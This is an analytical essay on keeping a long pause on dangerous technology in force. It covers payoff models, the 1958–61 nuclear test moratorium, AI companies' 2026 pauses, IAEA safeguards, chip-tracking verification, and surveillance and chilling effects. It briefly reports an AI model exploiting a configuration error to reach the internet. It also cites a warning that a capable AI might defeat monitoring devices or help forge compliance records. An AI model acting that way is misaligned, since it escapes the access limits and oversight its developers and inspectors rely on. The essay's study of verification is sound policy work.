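A party does better by complying if it is sure its rival will comply, because 50 is more than 40, and by defecting if it is sure its rival will defect. Mutual restraint and mutual defection are therefore both equilibria, meaning neither side can improve its result by changing course alone. With these numbers, a party should comply if it thinks the chance that its rival will comply is above two in three. Stocker's spiral is then a real possibility, but it can also run the other way, with growing confidence making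 restraint more attractive.

Suppose the final settlement is worth only 30 to each party. A party that defects alone still gets 40, so each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Both therefore defect and get 20, when they could have had 30 by complying. In this case Stocker is right, and even complete trust would not save the pause. His conclusion depends on whether a party gains by breaking the rule even when everyone else complies.

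A guarantee of 45 moves a party from the second situation into the first, but the party should still comply only if it is at least 80 per cent confident that its rival will comply. The need for trust grows quickly with the number of parties. In the original case, where the settlement is worth 50, if ten parties decided independently and any one of them could end the pause alone, each would have to be about 96 per cent confident in each of the other nine.

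Stocker compares a defector to the Allies, who built nuclear weapons despite the danger to humanity in order to deny them to the Axis powers. They acted largely from fear of what a rival might do, as a party in the first situation would if it lost confidence. The fear was exaggerated, since the German project never came close to a weapon. Allied intelligence learned this late in 1944, but the American project continued, and the physicist Joseph Rotblat was almost the only person to leave it for that reason. Reassurance may therefore have to come before a party builds up its own programme, because an established programme has other uses and other supporters.

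### What length does to the odds

Small yearly risks of a breach add up just as existential risks do. If the chance of a breach is 0.1 per cent a year, the pause has a 90 per cent chance of lasting 100 years and a 37 per cent chance of lasting 1,000. Its chance of lasting the 10,000 years that MacAskill once suggested is about one in 22,000. If a hundred parties were able to break the pause, keeping the total risk even at 0.1 per cent a year would require each of them to break it, on average, no more than once in 100,000 years.

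The calculation assumes the risk stays constant. It might fall as parties get used to the rule, or rise as economic growth makes the forbidden acts cheaper.

A longer pause also strengthens Stocker's argument, because a party that expects the pause to fail long before its end has little reason to wait. Suppose the party expecting 50 would get nothing if somebody else broke the pause first. If the risk of a breach is 0.1 per cent a year, a 100-year pause is worth about 45 to the party at the start, so it stays. A 1,000-year pause is worth only about 18, so the party defects at once and takes the 40. Defecting becomes the better choice when the pause is longer than about 220 years, even though the party's values and the enforcer's skill are the same.

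Few people would live to see the settlement. Stocker doubts that 500 generations would sacrifice their own interests for descendants further from them in time than the builders of the pyramids are. He suggests that people might need far longer lives to sustain the effort, but whether to extend life that much is one of the questions the reflection was supposed to consider. Impatience can also discourage defection. An impatient ruler has little reason to launch a fleet of probes to other galaxies, because it would bring him nothing for millions of years. He has much more reason to build a superintelligence that could make him powerful within months.

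Stocker's best reply to his own objections is that computers might make the reflection so short that anyone would have little time to defect. He cites an estimate that a planet-sized machine could perform 10⁴² operations a second, a million times as many as all the human thinking in history took. But he points out that humanity would first have to build the machine, and the race could take place during construction.

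### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958–61

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958 without a treaty, inspectors or any agreed penalty. President Eisenhower had offered to suspend American tests for a year from 31 October, the day talks on a permanent ban opened in Geneva. The Soviet Union carried out two more tests in the first days of November, and then all three countries refrained from testing.

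In December 1959 Eisenhower announced that from the new year the United States would consider itself free to resume nuclear testing, but would give notice before it did. The Soviet government had said that it would not test again unless the Western powers did. For the next twenty months only these statements restrained the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union, yet none of them tested. France, which had never joined the moratorium, exploded its first bomb in the Sahara in February 1960. Meanwhile, scientists at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, secretly ran several dozen experiments with nuclear yields so tiny that Eisenhower did not count them as tests.

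The Soviet Union announced at the end of August 1961 that it would resume nuclear testing, and did so on 1 September. By early November it had carried out more than fifty explosions, including the largest in history, at about 50 megatons. A series that large takes months to prepare, so the Soviet Union must have been preparing while the diplomats were still talking in Geneva. The United States resumed underground testing within two weeks, but needed until April 1962 to begin its own large series in the atmosphere.

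The twenty months count against the strong form of Stocker's argument. Each side knew that the other was free to resume testing and might do so, but neither rushed to go first. As long as both valued the other's restraint more than new tests of their own, neither had reason to test first. The pause ended when staying in it became less valuable to the Soviet Union. The Soviet government blamed the French tests and Western threats during that summer's crisis over Berlin, and its generals had weapons they wanted to test. Detection could not have deterred the Soviet government, because it did not try to hide the explosions. It risked only protests and American tests in return.

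In March 1962 President Kennedy said that the United States would never again offer a moratorium without inspection. Yet the following year the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They could negotiate again because the Soviet breach of the moratorium, although it spread fallout, had not decided the contest between them. A state that broke a long pause by launching probes might leave its rivals with nothing to negotiate about.

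When the Soviet Union resumed atmospheric nuclear testing first, part of its gain was the months the United States needed to catch up. In a long pause, parties could reduce this gain, G, by staying ready to follow a defector quickly. But a party with a fleet ready to follow could also use it to move first, so this readiness both makes a first move less profitable and gives the enforcer less time to stop one.

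### AI developers in 2026

Several companies that build advanced AI faced a similar choice in 2026, when they had to decide whether to slow down without knowing what their rivals would do. Their pauses lasted only days or weeks.

Anthropic, a leading AI developer, had promised to stop training any model that reached a given capability threshold unless it could be certain that the model would be safe. It dropped this pledge in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports an executive's explanation that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the policy's argument that if one developer paused while others continued with weak safeguards,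 the least careful developers would set the pace and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research.

This is the reasoning of a party that expects to comply alone and get nothing. It may have been sincere, but a company that simply wanted to keep going would say the same. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the Oxford-based research group GovAI said it at first disliked the change, mainly because it made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. GovAI became more positive on closer study because the new policy required more public reporting, but it still feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse. If they did, the resulting loss of confidence would be an example of Stocker's spiral.

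OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, did stop alone that September. It suspended training of its most capable models after one of them exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. It resumed on 1 October after strengthening its defences, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI later said the pause had hurt it competitively. So a company will sometimes accept a loss that its rivals do not share, at least for 11 days and just after an alarming incident with its own systems.

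By then OpenAI and Anthropic were both asking for coordination. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff at a meeting about the idea of a voluntary pause with rival laboratories, though agreement might be hard to reach. The next day Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), a plan for slowing down without halting. He committed Anthropic to only one step on its own, giving outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have. Limits on the rate of progress would need agreement among companies in democratic countries, and then among governments, including authoritarian ones. He argued that coordination could give developers time for safety work without loss of commercial advantage. Altman backed the idea and, according to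 Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026), accepted that the shift towards safety would require some sacrifice.

Companies may not be free to make such a bargain. Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination were legally difficult and would need government support. UA.News' Chinese-language article *六周的暂停期与"上限"限制* explains that competitors who agree to slow down together could be accused of running a cartel, and reports that OpenAI had asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal. Laws against price-fixing can therefore keep companies from giving each other the assurances that would make restraint rational.

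On 30 November Anthropic went further on its own, postponing the main training run of its next model from November until at least January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that no security incident prompted the decision. The company also adopted an experimental rule to wait 14 days before using any new frontier-advancing model for research on making later models more capable. Smaller-scale research continued during the delay, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), and Amodei said only legislation could ensure that everyone complied.

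Anthropic may have given up little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used a model of AI progress to estimate that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thought this slightly too low. The 14-day rule, if Anthropic kept to it throughout the coming acceleration, would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. These figures depend on a speculative model, but they suggest that a company can announce a pause of several weeks without falling far behind. If so, Anthropic's restraint is only weak evidence that it would accept a pause that set it back substantially.

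A critical blog post, *Same Song, New Ticker*, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or could see when training began. It nevertheless accepts that the company delayed something, because the prospectus for its stock market listing had already disclosed a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. That risk made the claim more believable than the company's promise alone could. The same blogger had earlier mocked Anthropic's pledge to slow down if every rival did the same, on the grounds that one of them never would. A conditional pledge is the right choice for a party that would keep to a pause if the others did, but it commits the party to nothing when somebody is bound to refuse.

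It is unclear whether Anthropic would want to pause even if everyone else did. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" for three reasons: authoritarian states must not build the technology first, its benefits are great, and he believes developers can build it safely. Universal compliance would address only the first reason. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a commentary on the essay, therefore asks Amodei whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined. If he would, better assurance that rivals would comply could persuade Anthropic to join. Otherwise, Anthropic would still prefer to continue after everyone else had stopped, and someone would have to offer it further incentives to stay in the pause or threaten to penalize it for leaving.

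OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day, argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. But as UA.News points out, the company did not specify what would happen to a developer that broke the rules. The proposal therefore leaves L in the model undefined.

American law could penalize American companies for breaking the pause, but not Chinese ones. Lifland thinks it would take many years of slowdown to make the risk very small, far longer than the American lead over China, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. He would have the United States pause AI research first, partly to convince China that it was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race regardless, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing. This strategy is sensible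 if China would rather stop together than race, and the initial pause is a way to find out. If China would race regardless, the United States will have lost some of its lead by pausing.

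## Detecting violations without watching opinion

To stop a violation, an enforcer has to notice it and act before the result becomes permanent. Let D be the time it needs to detect a violation, R the time it needs to respond, and B the breakout time. The basic requirement is

D + R < B.

Suppose a forbidden machine takes 90 days to build, and the states enforcing the pause need 30 days to agree on a response and carry it out. Inspectors then have 60 days to discover the project. Visits every 30 days will always find it in time, but if visits come every 90 days on a published timetable, a party that starts work the day after one will always finish. Making the visits random partly makes up for their being less frequent. If inspectors come on random days, once every 90 days on average, there is a 49 per cent chance that at least one visit falls within the 60 days. With the payoffs used above,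 where a successful violation gains 100 and a failed one loses 20, a party that expects 50 from the final settlement will comply if the chance of being caught is at least 42 per cent, so these visits would deter it. A party that expects only 30 complies above 58 per cent, so inspectors would have to come about every 69 days on average.

Negotiators can also make B longer. Before the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, American officials estimated that the country could produce enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb within two or three months. The agreement cut Iran's centrifuges and its stock of enriched uranium, which raised the estimate to about a year. It also allowed up to 24 days for settling a dispute over access to a suspicious site. That delay would have been dangerous if Iran needed only two months to produce the uranium, but the other parties could accept it once Iran needed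 about a year.

### How nuclear inspectors set their deadlines

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states keep civilian nuclear material out of weapons, has worked on this problem for more than half a century. Its inspectors start from a quantity and a time. The IAEA defines the "significant quantity" as the approximate amount of nuclear material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. This figure allows for losses during manufacture and differs from a critical mass, the smallest amount that can sustain a chain reaction. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, criticizes how often people misstate what the figure means.

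Conversion time is the time a state would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a bomb. The table lists it alongside the numerical detection goals that the IAEA used for many years.

| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Older detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | One month |
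| The same materials as oxides or other pure compounds | The same | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| The same materials in used reactor fuel | The same | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

The conversion times assume the state has already built and tested everything else it needs. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* says that, on that assumption, detection time should roughly match conversion time, although inspectors may accept a longer detection time in a state where they have found no sign of undeclared nuclear work.

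The old goals did not meet this standard for metal. Inspectors who came every month could arrive weeks after a state had turned stolen plutonium into bomb parts. Even if detection took only as long as conversion, D would equal B, leaving no time for R. The conversion times omit transport and final assembly, which would add some extra time, but probably less than a divided UN Security Council would need.

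An older edition of the IAEA's glossary defined detection time as the maximum time that may pass between a diversion and its discovery. The current edition, from 2022, gives no numerical goals and calls detection time an estimate of the time available, which planners use to decide how often to inspect. Both a state considering cheating and the states relying on inspectors would find it easier to hold inspectors to the old definition.

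Measurement error also limits what inspectors can detect. They can count sealed fuel rods exactly, but a plant that dissolves used fuel handles plutonium in liquids and powders, which have to be measured. If such a plant processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and its operators can measure the flow to within 1 per cent, the uncertainty is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. A thief could take a little each week and keep the total loss within that uncertainty, so inspectors need cameras and seals as well as accounts.

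Secret plants are harder still to detect, because inspectors have no declared material to count. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that 182 states had comprehensive safeguards agreements, which cover all their peaceful nuclear activities. Of these, 137 also had an additional protocol in force, which gives inspectors more information and wider access. The IAEA concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 75 of those 137 states. For another 61, it could conclude this only about declared material. So after decades of practice tracking a rare, radioactive material, inspectors could give their strongest assurance for about two in five of the 182 states.

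### Watching materials instead of people

Nuclear safeguards show how an enforcer can watch a dangerous activity without watching what people say about it. The parties first pick an ingredient that the forbidden act requires and few places can produce. Each party declares how much it has and where. Inspectors compare the declarations with production and shipping records, count or weigh the stock, and put seals and cameras on the places where material could leave. They also look for secret supplies, for instance by taking environmental samples or studying satellite images. If the figures don't match, they ask for an explanation and, if necessary, visit the site.

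None of these steps requires knowing anyone's opinion. A physicist at the plant could publish weekly essays demanding an end to the pause without changing the amount of plutonium in the vault. The enforcer also learns more from checking the vault than from reading the essays, because most people who argue for a forbidden act cannot carry it out.

Space launches are another bottleneck, and they seem easy to monitor. Satellites with infrared sensors can spot a large rocket almost as soon as its engines fire, without anyone's cooperation. But for a fast interstellar probe, the breakout time may end at launch, because the enforcer could detect the probe within a minute and still have no way to catch it. Inspectors would have to examine payloads before launch or, perhaps better, monitor the source of the enormous energy such a probe needs, such as a giant laser or a very large stock of fuel.

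### AI chips and data centres

Training a leading AI model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips working together for weeks or months, and only a handful of companies can make these chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes the hardware as nested levels, with chips on circuit boards, boards in servers, and servers in clusters inside data centres. Inspectors could count at any of these levels. They might also want to know about the workload, which is the program the cluster runs.

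The breakout time depends on the number of chips. Suppose the rule forbids any training run of 10²⁶ operations or more. A chip like Nvidia's H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second and in practice achieves perhaps 40 per cent of that. A hidden cluster of 10,000 such chips would need about 290 days to reach the limit, and 100,000 chips would need 29. Better training methods also shorten the time. If the computation needed for the same result fell by two-thirds each year, the smaller cluster would need 96 days after one year and 32 after two. Inspections that were frequent enough at the start of the pause could therefore be too infrequent two years later, even if nobody had bought more chips.

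*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking AI chips because a secret data centre would be difficult to find by looking for the building. A cluster of 10,000 chips draws about as much electricity as a medium-sized factory and could sit inside one. Very few factories can make the chips, so a registry could start there and record each sale, transfer and scrapping. It would be least effective for the millions of chips already sold.

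*Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes six largely independent layers of checks, so that a cheater who beat one would still have to beat the others. One layer is security features built into the chips, two use separate devices attached to the hardware, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. Much of this technology does not yet exist or has not been tested against a determined attacker. The table separates what inspectors could use soon from what engineers still have to develop.

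| Method | What an inspector learns | State of development in 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Sales records and a chip registry | Who holds how many chips | Usable now for new chips |
| Visits to declared data centres | Whether the registered chips are there | Usable now if owners admit inspectors |
| Interviews and whistleblower programmes | Whether insiders know of a violation | Usable now, but reliability is uncertain |
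| Software that reports a chip's location | Roughly where the chip is | Early, voluntary products |
| Limits on the links between chips | Whether the chips can do a large training run together | Designs without a proven record at scale |
| Monitoring devices and features built into chips | What kind of workload ran | Research and prototypes |
| Rerunning parts of a declared training run | Whether the declared program is the one that ran | Research |

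Inspectors could enforce limits on the links between chips by checking cables and switches, without needing to see the data. Chips that train a large model together have to exchange huge amounts of data constantly, but a small group of chips can answer users' questions while exchanging little data with the rest of the building. If inspectors allowed fast links only inside small groups, the owner could run existing models but would struggle to train a large new one. However, researchers keep finding ways to train models over slower links, which weakens this approach.

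Other methods come closer to watching opinion. A data centre that runs a chatbot contains millions of private conversations. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* discusses inference classifiers, programs that would sort what people use a running model for. Such a program would probably have to read both forbidden research and essays about it to tell them apart. Limits on how much computation people may use, or how they may connect chips, are much safer for debate than limits on what they may ask a model.

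The same paper warns that it may be very difficult to build checks that a highly capable AI can't defeat. Such a system might find a flaw in the monitoring device or help its owner forge the records. In Ord's version of the long reflection, inspectors would have to keep anyone from building such a system. In MacAskill's, they might have to catch a party that already has one and is using it to cheat.

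### When inspection reveals too much

States have often refused inspections even when they had nothing forbidden to hide. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains this with a model of two states, one that might build weapons and another that wants to stop it. An agreement has to be transparent enough for the second state to catch cheating without making the first too vulnerable to attack. An inspector who visits a base to look for forbidden missiles may also learn how to bomb the base.

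Inspections must reveal enough to deter violations, but not so much that a rival could gain by attacking the inspected state. Suppose deterring a violation requires a 60 per cent chance of detecting it. If the inspected state can allow up to an 80 per cent chance before its rival learns too much, any level between 60 and 80 per cent will support a deal. If the limit is 50 per cent, no level will, and both states may arm or fight even though both would have preferred an agreement.

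Without this trade-off, a deal is always possible in the model, however much a state might gain by cheating. The inspected state could open itself completely to inspection, so its rival would see any violation at once. Neither would be worse off militarily than if they had raced, and both would save the cost of the race. The model overstates the inspectors' accuracy, since it assumes that they sometimes miss a violation but never report one that did not happen.

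In the paper's bleakest case, Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections. Coe and Vaynman argue that it did so because the United States was trying to overthrow Saddam Hussein and could use what inspectors learned. The obstruction looked like concealment, which contributed to the 2003 invasion. Between the world wars, Britain resisted broad inspections that might expose its military weaknesses, while France would not accept limits on armies without them. The great powers did agree to limit battleships, which their spies could count from outside. Coe and Vaynman find the same trade-off in Cold War negotiations. They calculate that the arms races in these three settings made up almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries, though the trade-off need not have caused all of it.

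How severe the trade-off is depends on what inspectors have to look at. Plants that make fissile material are large, few and slow, so a small number of visits is enough. Turning that material into a weapon is quick and could happen at any military base, and workers could pass it off as tests of conventional explosives. Inspectors would have to go nearly everywhere to enforce a ban on that step. Drafters of a long pause would therefore do well to forbid the earliest step that needs large equipment, even if people fear the last step most.

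An open society also has much less to lose from inspections than a government that hides corruption and discontent. Inspectors can reveal few important secrets in a country where a free press already reports on the economy and the armed forces, and where private firms own the plants. Inspection is one of the few areas where open debate and enforcement help each other.

AI makes the trade-off worse because the same chips serve hospitals, chatbots and armies, and a data centre may hold trade secrets next to military work. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines the general problem of how states can restrict military uses of a technology without giving up civilian ones. When the two uses look alike, inspectors have to look more closely, and when they share a building, a close inspection reveals more sensitive information.

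### Inspections that show only compliance

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state suspected of a violation can protect its secrets during a surprise inspection through a procedure called managed access. The state may cover equipment, log off computers and lock away papers. It may also let inspectors choose a few rooms at random instead of touring the whole site. If it refuses access to something, it must make every reasonable effort to show in another way that the thing is unrelated to the suspected violation. But no state requested a surprise inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so the procedure has had little testing where suspicion is greatest.

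Physicists have tried to go further and prove that a state is complying while revealing nothing else. In *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (2014), Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to check that an object is a real warhead without learning its design. Inspectors shine neutrons through a reference warhead and through the object, and detectors behind each one count the neutrons that get through. The pattern of counts must stay secret, so the host secretly loads each detector in advance with the complement of its expected count. If 300 neutrons should reach a detector, the host loads 700, and the total is 1,000. For a genuine object every detector reads about 1,000, which tells the inspectors nothing about its design. A fake lets through a different pattern of neutrons, so some totals differ noticeably from 1,000.

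The host might load the detectors with false numbers to match a fake warhead. To prevent this, the host has to prepare two sets of detectors, and the inspectors decide by lot which set goes behind the reference warhead and which goes behind the item being inspected. A set doctored for the fake has an even chance of ending up behind the reference warhead, where it would give the wrong totals. If the host cheats this way five times, inspectors have a 97 per cent chance of catching it at least once. A later laboratory demonstration used metal cubes instead of warheads. The method cannot show that the reference warhead is real, so inspectors still need another reason to trust it.

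Yonadav Shavit (2023), in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, suggests a similar approach for AI. Chips would occasionally record a short fingerprint of the model they were training, which nobody could use to reconstruct it. The developer would later have to produce a training record that matched the fingerprints. Inspectors, or a machine that both sides trusted, would rerun random pieces of the record to check the claimed results, and would disclose only the verdict. This would still require chips that record accurately and a way to find chips missing from the register.

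### When there is no bottleneck

Detecting violations this way depends on the forbidden act needing something rare. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom imagines a different history, in which the physicist Leo Szilard thinks of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and it turns out that anyone can set off a nuclear explosion by sending a current through metal between two sheets of glass. Nobody could remove all the glass, metal and batteries from the world, so sooner or later somebody would destroy a city.

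Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most are white, meaning beneficial, but one might be black, meaning a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states cannot reliably stop every individual from breaking the law, the world cannot reliably solve its most serious coordination problems, and people have many different motives, with a few willing to cause mass destruction even at great harm to themselves. Devastation means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be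 unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

His argument for near-total surveillance applies only when a technology is so destructive and easy to use that individuals or small groups could do the damage, the materials are available everywhere, and some of the people who would use them cannot be deterred. For other dangers he prefers other remedies. If states have an incentive to strike first, they need a way to settle disputes, which they cannot get by watching their citizens. If millions of people slowly pollute the air, governments can punish them afterwards.

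In the narrow case, states would have to intercept people while they were still preparing. Bostrom describes a device that everyone wears around the neck, which he gives the deliberately Orwellian name "freedom tag". Its cameras and microphones send encrypted recordings to computers, which look for suspicious activity and pass it on to human officers. He calculates that the system could watch everyone for less than 1 per cent of world output if it cost about $140 per person a year. That figure is the price at which the system would become cheap, not an estimate of its current cost. For the 7.6 billion people alive in 2018, the total would be about $1.1 trillion, which was under 1 per cent of that year's world output adjusted for differences in local prices, and about 1.2 per cent at market exchange rates.

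False alarms might be the larger problem. Suppose one person in a million is planning an atrocity, or 8,000 people in a population of 8 billion. A system that caught 99 per cent of them and wrongly accused one innocent person in a thousand would flag about 7,900 real plotters and 8 million innocent people, roughly a thousand for each plotter. Bostrom thinks that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for each plotter. To get down to a hundred, the system could wrongly accuse only one innocent person in 10,000. In a long pause, the false suspects would probably include many who had merely talked about the forbidden act, since the microphones would mostly pick up talk.

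Such a system would take years to build, but a dangerous discovery might leave only days to respond. Bostrom therefore considers building it in advance and leaving most of it switched off, though he grants that this would make oppression more likely.

Critics object that technology also produces defences. Cheap vaccines, better masks or stronger immune systems might protect people from a home-made plague without surveillance. Defenders of Bostrom reply that an invention counts as this kind of black ball only if the available defences fail. They add that a vaccine protects people only after they receive it, whereas an attacker may need to succeed only once.

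The critics make a stronger case when they discuss who would do the watching. A world government that could suppress every private danger would want the most powerful technology for itself. Bostrom mentions that a global authority might keep nuclear weapons as a safeguard against breakout, and the surveillance tags he describes rely on AI to interpret the lives of everyone on Earth. A long pause that banned dangerous AI might need nearly the same kind of AI to enforce the ban. The critics also doubt that a state able to prevent disasters would use its power to do so, since existing states subsidise farming practices that damage the environment.

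Bostrom calls the vulnerable world hypothesis one reason in favour of this surveillance, but he doesn't say whether the surveillance is justified overall. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* questions two of his assumptions, arguing that few people want to cause a global catastrophe and that technological progress need not continue. The first point is reassuring only up to a certain level of danger. Even if just one person in a billion wanted to destroy the world, there would be eight such people, which is too many if each could do it alone. The second point matters more to a long pause, which could deliberately slow some dangerous research, although controls on research bring their own problems.

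A pause would need universal surveillance only if an ordinary person could commit an irreversible act with ordinary things. Probes and large training runs don't fit that description today, but they might as people grow richer and methods improve, so the enforcer has a strong reason to create new bottlenecks before the old ones disappear. In Bostrom's example from biology, governments could have a few closely watched companies make DNA to order instead of letting anyone buy a machine that makes it. Officials could then check orders for dangerous sequences without watching every home. He also mentions a cheaper version of the tag that only "individuals of heightened concern" would wear. That would spare most people, but critics of the pause would be obvious candidates for the list.

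### What surveillance does to reading and speech

Bostrom expects people who think that everything is on record to become "more guarded and blandly conventional". Researchers call this a chilling effect, in which people avoid lawful speech or reading because they fear being watched or punished. The best-known studies use Edward Snowden's revelations in June 2013 about how much internet traffic the US National Security Agency (NSA) was collecting.

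In *Chilling Effects* (2016), Jonathon Penney compared the trend in monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles before and after the revelations, over 32 months in all. The articles covered subjects such as al-Qaeda and car bombs, which he took from a list of keywords that the US Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media. Views had been rising, then dropped suddenly by roughly 20 to 30 per cent, depending on the comparison, and kept falling. Groups of less sensitive articles showed no similar break.

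A slow loss of interest in terrorism does not easily explain the sudden drop, but the data do not show who stopped reading or why. News also affects traffic to terrorism articles more than to most others. The counts left out mobile phone visits, which were growing quickly. This would have lowered the figures for the comparison articles too, but not necessarily by the same amount.

Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker, in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (2014), used Google's figures for 282 search terms in 11 countries. They asked people to rate how likely each term was to get them into trouble with the US government or to embarrass them in front of a friend. After June 2013, searches for terms rated likely to cause trouble with the government fell relative to the others. The drop was only a few per cent, much smaller than the one Penney found. Google publishes relative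 popularity instead of counts, so the number of searches lost is unknown. But the study covers many more topics than Penney's and separates fear of the government from ordinary embarrassment.

Other evidence suggests that people adapt. Sören Preibusch (2015), in *Privacy Behaviors After Snowden*, found that interest in privacy rose only briefly after the revelations and that few people made lasting changes to how they protected it. This is consistent with the other two studies, since a person can avoid a sensitive article without installing new software, but it is evidence against the idea that the whole public became frightened.

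In all three studies, the government was collecting communications. Someone who read about al-Qaeda in July 2013 had good reason to think that an agency might record it. A register of chips doesn't record what people read or write, so these results are weak evidence of how people would react to one, unless they believed that the inspectors read messages too. An enforcer that monitors only machines therefore has to make it easy for outsiders to check that it monitors nothing else.

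Elizabeth Stoycheff (2016), in *Under Surveillance*, tested speech more directly. She reminded some of her 255 participants that the NSA might be monitoring what they did online, then showed all of them an invented Facebook post about American air strikes on the Islamic State group and asked how willing they were to comment on it, share it or like it. The reminder made people who thought they held a minority opinion less willing to speak, especially if they considered surveillance justified. If that holds more widely, an enforcer cannot protect debate simply by persuading people that monitoring is necessary, and the pause's strongest supporters might be the most likely to hide their doubts about it.

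That is a lot to conclude from one experiment. Participants only reported what they would do, and only on one topic, and findings about subgroups in a sample of 255 people often fail to hold up. Other research also casts doubt on brief reminders of being watched. Early experiments suggested that pictures of eyes on a wall make people more generous, but *Artificial Surveillance Cues Do Not Increase Generosity* (Stefanie Northover and colleagues, 2017) combined the available studies and found no overall effect. People may learn to ignore a picture, or a line in a form, much sooner than they would learn to ignore police who make arrests.

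Evidence on that kind of surveillance comes from East Germany, where roughly one person in a hundred informed for the Stasi, the secret police. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2021) compares neighbouring counties on either side of regional borders. The Stasi's regional offices recruited at different rates, so otherwise similar counties had different numbers of informers. After reunification, people in the more heavily watched counties trusted others less, were less likely to vote, earned less and were more often unemployed. The comparison assumes that nothing else important changed at the borders, which the researchers tested in several ways but could not prove.

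For *The Chilling Effects of Surveillance and Human Rights*, Daragh Murray and colleagues (2024) interviewed activists and others in Uganda and Zimbabwe, who similarly described censoring themselves and becoming wary of whom they met. Interviews cannot show how common this is, but these come from people living today under governments that also punish opponents.

Neither study can separate the effects of surveillance from those of punishment. The Stasi frightened people by recruiting their friends and ruining lives over remarks. Inspectors who count chips and report only violations would do neither. Whistleblower programmes need more care, because they ask people to report on colleagues. Allowing a laboratory worker to report an unregistered cluster is a way to monitor machines, but if the same worker could also earn a reward for reporting that a colleague had called the pause a mistake, the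 laboratory would have informers monitoring opinion.

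## Technical knowledge that makes violations easier

An enforcer that monitors only machines doesn't need to restrict speech as long as nothing people publish changes how many machines a violation requires. But a published method can reduce that number. Someone who posts a way to train a forbidden AI with fewer machines hasn't built one, but the post shortens the breakout time of every party that reads it, including parties the author has never heard of.

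More efficient training methods could greatly shorten the time a small, unmonitored set of chips needs to match a forbidden training run. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that wants to halt the race to superintelligence. It would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ operations but let people keep up to 16 H100 chips without monitoring. At 40 per cent of their peak speed, 16 such chips would need about five years to reach the limit. If computing needs fell by two-thirds a year, the rate used in the earlier example of a hidden cluster and in the estimate the draft relies on, then after three years the same chips could match the forbidden result in about ten weeks. A single invention can also provide much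 of this saving at once. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is credited with a 7.2-fold saving, which would cut five years to about eight months.

A small cluster might gain less than this. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites evidence that the benefit of several of the most important improvements depends on the scale of the training run.

### Argument, evidence and instructions

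*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. The information can be detailed data, such as a blueprint for a bomb, or a general idea from which a capable developer may work out the rest. Showing that a bomb is possible also encourages others to try to build one. Even repeating published information can be hazardous if it points an adversary to the most promising of many options.

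For a long pause, it helps to sort statements by what they offer a defector and what they offer the debate.

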